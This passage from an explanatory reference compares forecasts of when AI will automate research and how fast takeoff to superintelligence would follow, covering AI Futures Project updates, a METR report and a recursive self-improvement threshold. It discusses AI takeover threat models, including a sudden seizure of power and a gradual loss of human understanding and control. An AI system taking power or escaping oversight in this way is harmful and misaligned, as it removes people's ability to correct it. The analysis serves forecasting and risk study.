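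In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) slowed the modeled takeoff somewhat in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because a company has to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm. Halstead then adjusted the results by hand. The model leaves out AI speeding up chip design, and he thought including it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. So he capped takeoff at ten years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter and two years in a third quarter. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff of six months.

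METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on 5 November. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In April, Lifland had not expected even an easier milestone until 2030.

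A revision that large based on one report is a reason for caution about the next one. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return that year, but probably won't.

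Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, has become alarmed as well. Mother Jones quotes him, speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. These warnings are about an abrupt event. They don't contradict his old range of 3 to 30 years from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, because if the world turned weird when ChatGPT came out in 2022, four of those years have already passed.

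The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Part of the gap with the AI Futures Project comes from the panel's demanding definition, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

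### Is AI research already feeding itself?

Much of the disagreement over speed is about one feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stop adding staff and chips. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is:

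r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is how much faster algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which they put at about 1. The variable e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. So e has to exceed about 0.15, which means each extra point has to increase effective research by more than about 15%.

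Cunningham and colleagues calculate the actual value roughly. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest value could be nearer the threshold.

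METR's November estimate is compatible with this. Progress can double in speed while companies keep buying chips, and still slow down if they stop.

Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely near-term acceleration is narrow, in software, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the result quickly. That narrowness may matter more to the whimper story than the date, because it could speed up divergence in every institution that uses AI without much helping the people trying to repair the targets.

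### An early date and a short takeoff

An early arrival date for an automated coder does not necessarily mean a fast transition to superintelligence. The coder could arrive in 2028 and take ten years to become superintelligence, or arrive in 2048 and take six months.

The AI Futures Project gives numbers that show how little the starting date settles. In the group's older model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each would take 1.2 times as long if the only thing improving were AI's judgment about which experiments to run. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. By this reference's arithmetic, ten doublings take 19 months at the first rate and 13 years at the second, starting on the same day. (The full model also includes growing supplies of chips, which would shorten the 13 years.)

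An early date still makes a short takeoff more likely in this model. Across all the simulations, 17% accelerated at least as sharply as the older model, compared with 35% of those in which AI matched the best human coders by 2027. Most of these early simulations were therefore slower than the older model.

Kokotajlo isn't sure the relationship holds. Part of him thinks that if the crucial milestone comes late, takeoff should be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. The first systems to reach it will probably waste computing power, leaving many easy improvements to make.

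A forecast of 2050 fits at least three histories, and only the first involves slow erosion. In the first, AI spreads through courts and ministries in the 2030s, and people gradually lose track of what it does. In the second, AI stays too unreliable for that kind of work until 2049, when a new method running on decades' worth of chips surpasses everyone within months. This history has no whimper because capable AI never spends a long period running things badly. In the third, people use the extra decades to correct their targets.

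### How much of the story would fit

None of these forecasts includes a date for wide use of AI, so the windows in the table are this reference's own calculations. Each window ends when AI becomes far superhuman. For the AI Futures Project, that is one to three years after the milestone, as in Lifland's odds. For the two surveys, it is two to thirty years after human-level AI, because AI Impacts asked about those intervals.

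One column counts from the end of 2026, for readers who think AI is already widely used. The other counts from early 2031, when half of American firms would be using AI if the Census trend continued.

| Forecast | Far-superhuman AI | Years from end of 2026 | Years from early 2031 | Steps with time to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (superhuman researcher by end of 2027) | End of 2028 to end of 2030 | 2 to 4 | None | Divergence, quick repairs, loss of understanding inside AI companies |
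| Lifland, April 2026 (automated coder in mid-2030) | Mid-2031 to mid-2033 | 4.5 to 6.5 | About 0.5 to 2.5 | The same, plus dependence in software and some office work |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey (human level in 2047) | 2049 to 2077 | 22 to 50 | 18 to 46 | All six |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 (AGI in 2050) | 2052 to 2080 | 25 to 53 | 21 to 49 | All six |

The first window may be too long, since Lifland's one to three years start from an automated coder, an earlier milestone than a superhuman researcher. It is still long enough for a repair like Facebook's, which took just over two years, and for companies to hand over most of their programming to AI, which took one of them ten months. It is too short for Congress to replace a failing law or for most courts and hospitals to become dependent on AI. If people lost control on this schedule, it would be through a sudden seizure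 of power or the version of the story set inside an AI lab.

In the last two rows, there is enough time for every step to happen, but also for people to correct what goes wrong. Eighteen to 49 years would leave time for between one and three reforms as slow as the one that replaced No Child Left Behind. Whether that would be enough depends on how often targets fail and whether anyone can still tell when they do, and the surveys didn't cover either question.

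The AI Futures Project's dates also assume no deliberate slowdown. Since August the group has forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and its November post excludes any substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a big assumption in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

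If companies stopped training more capable AI for three years from 2027 but kept selling what they had, the first row's date for far-superhuman AI would move to between the end of 2031 and the end of 2033. Existing systems would keep spreading into offices and police departments during the pause. The pause would make an abrupt takeover less likely while it lasted and give people three more years to repair their targets, but it would also allow extra time for the broad deployment that the whimper story requires.
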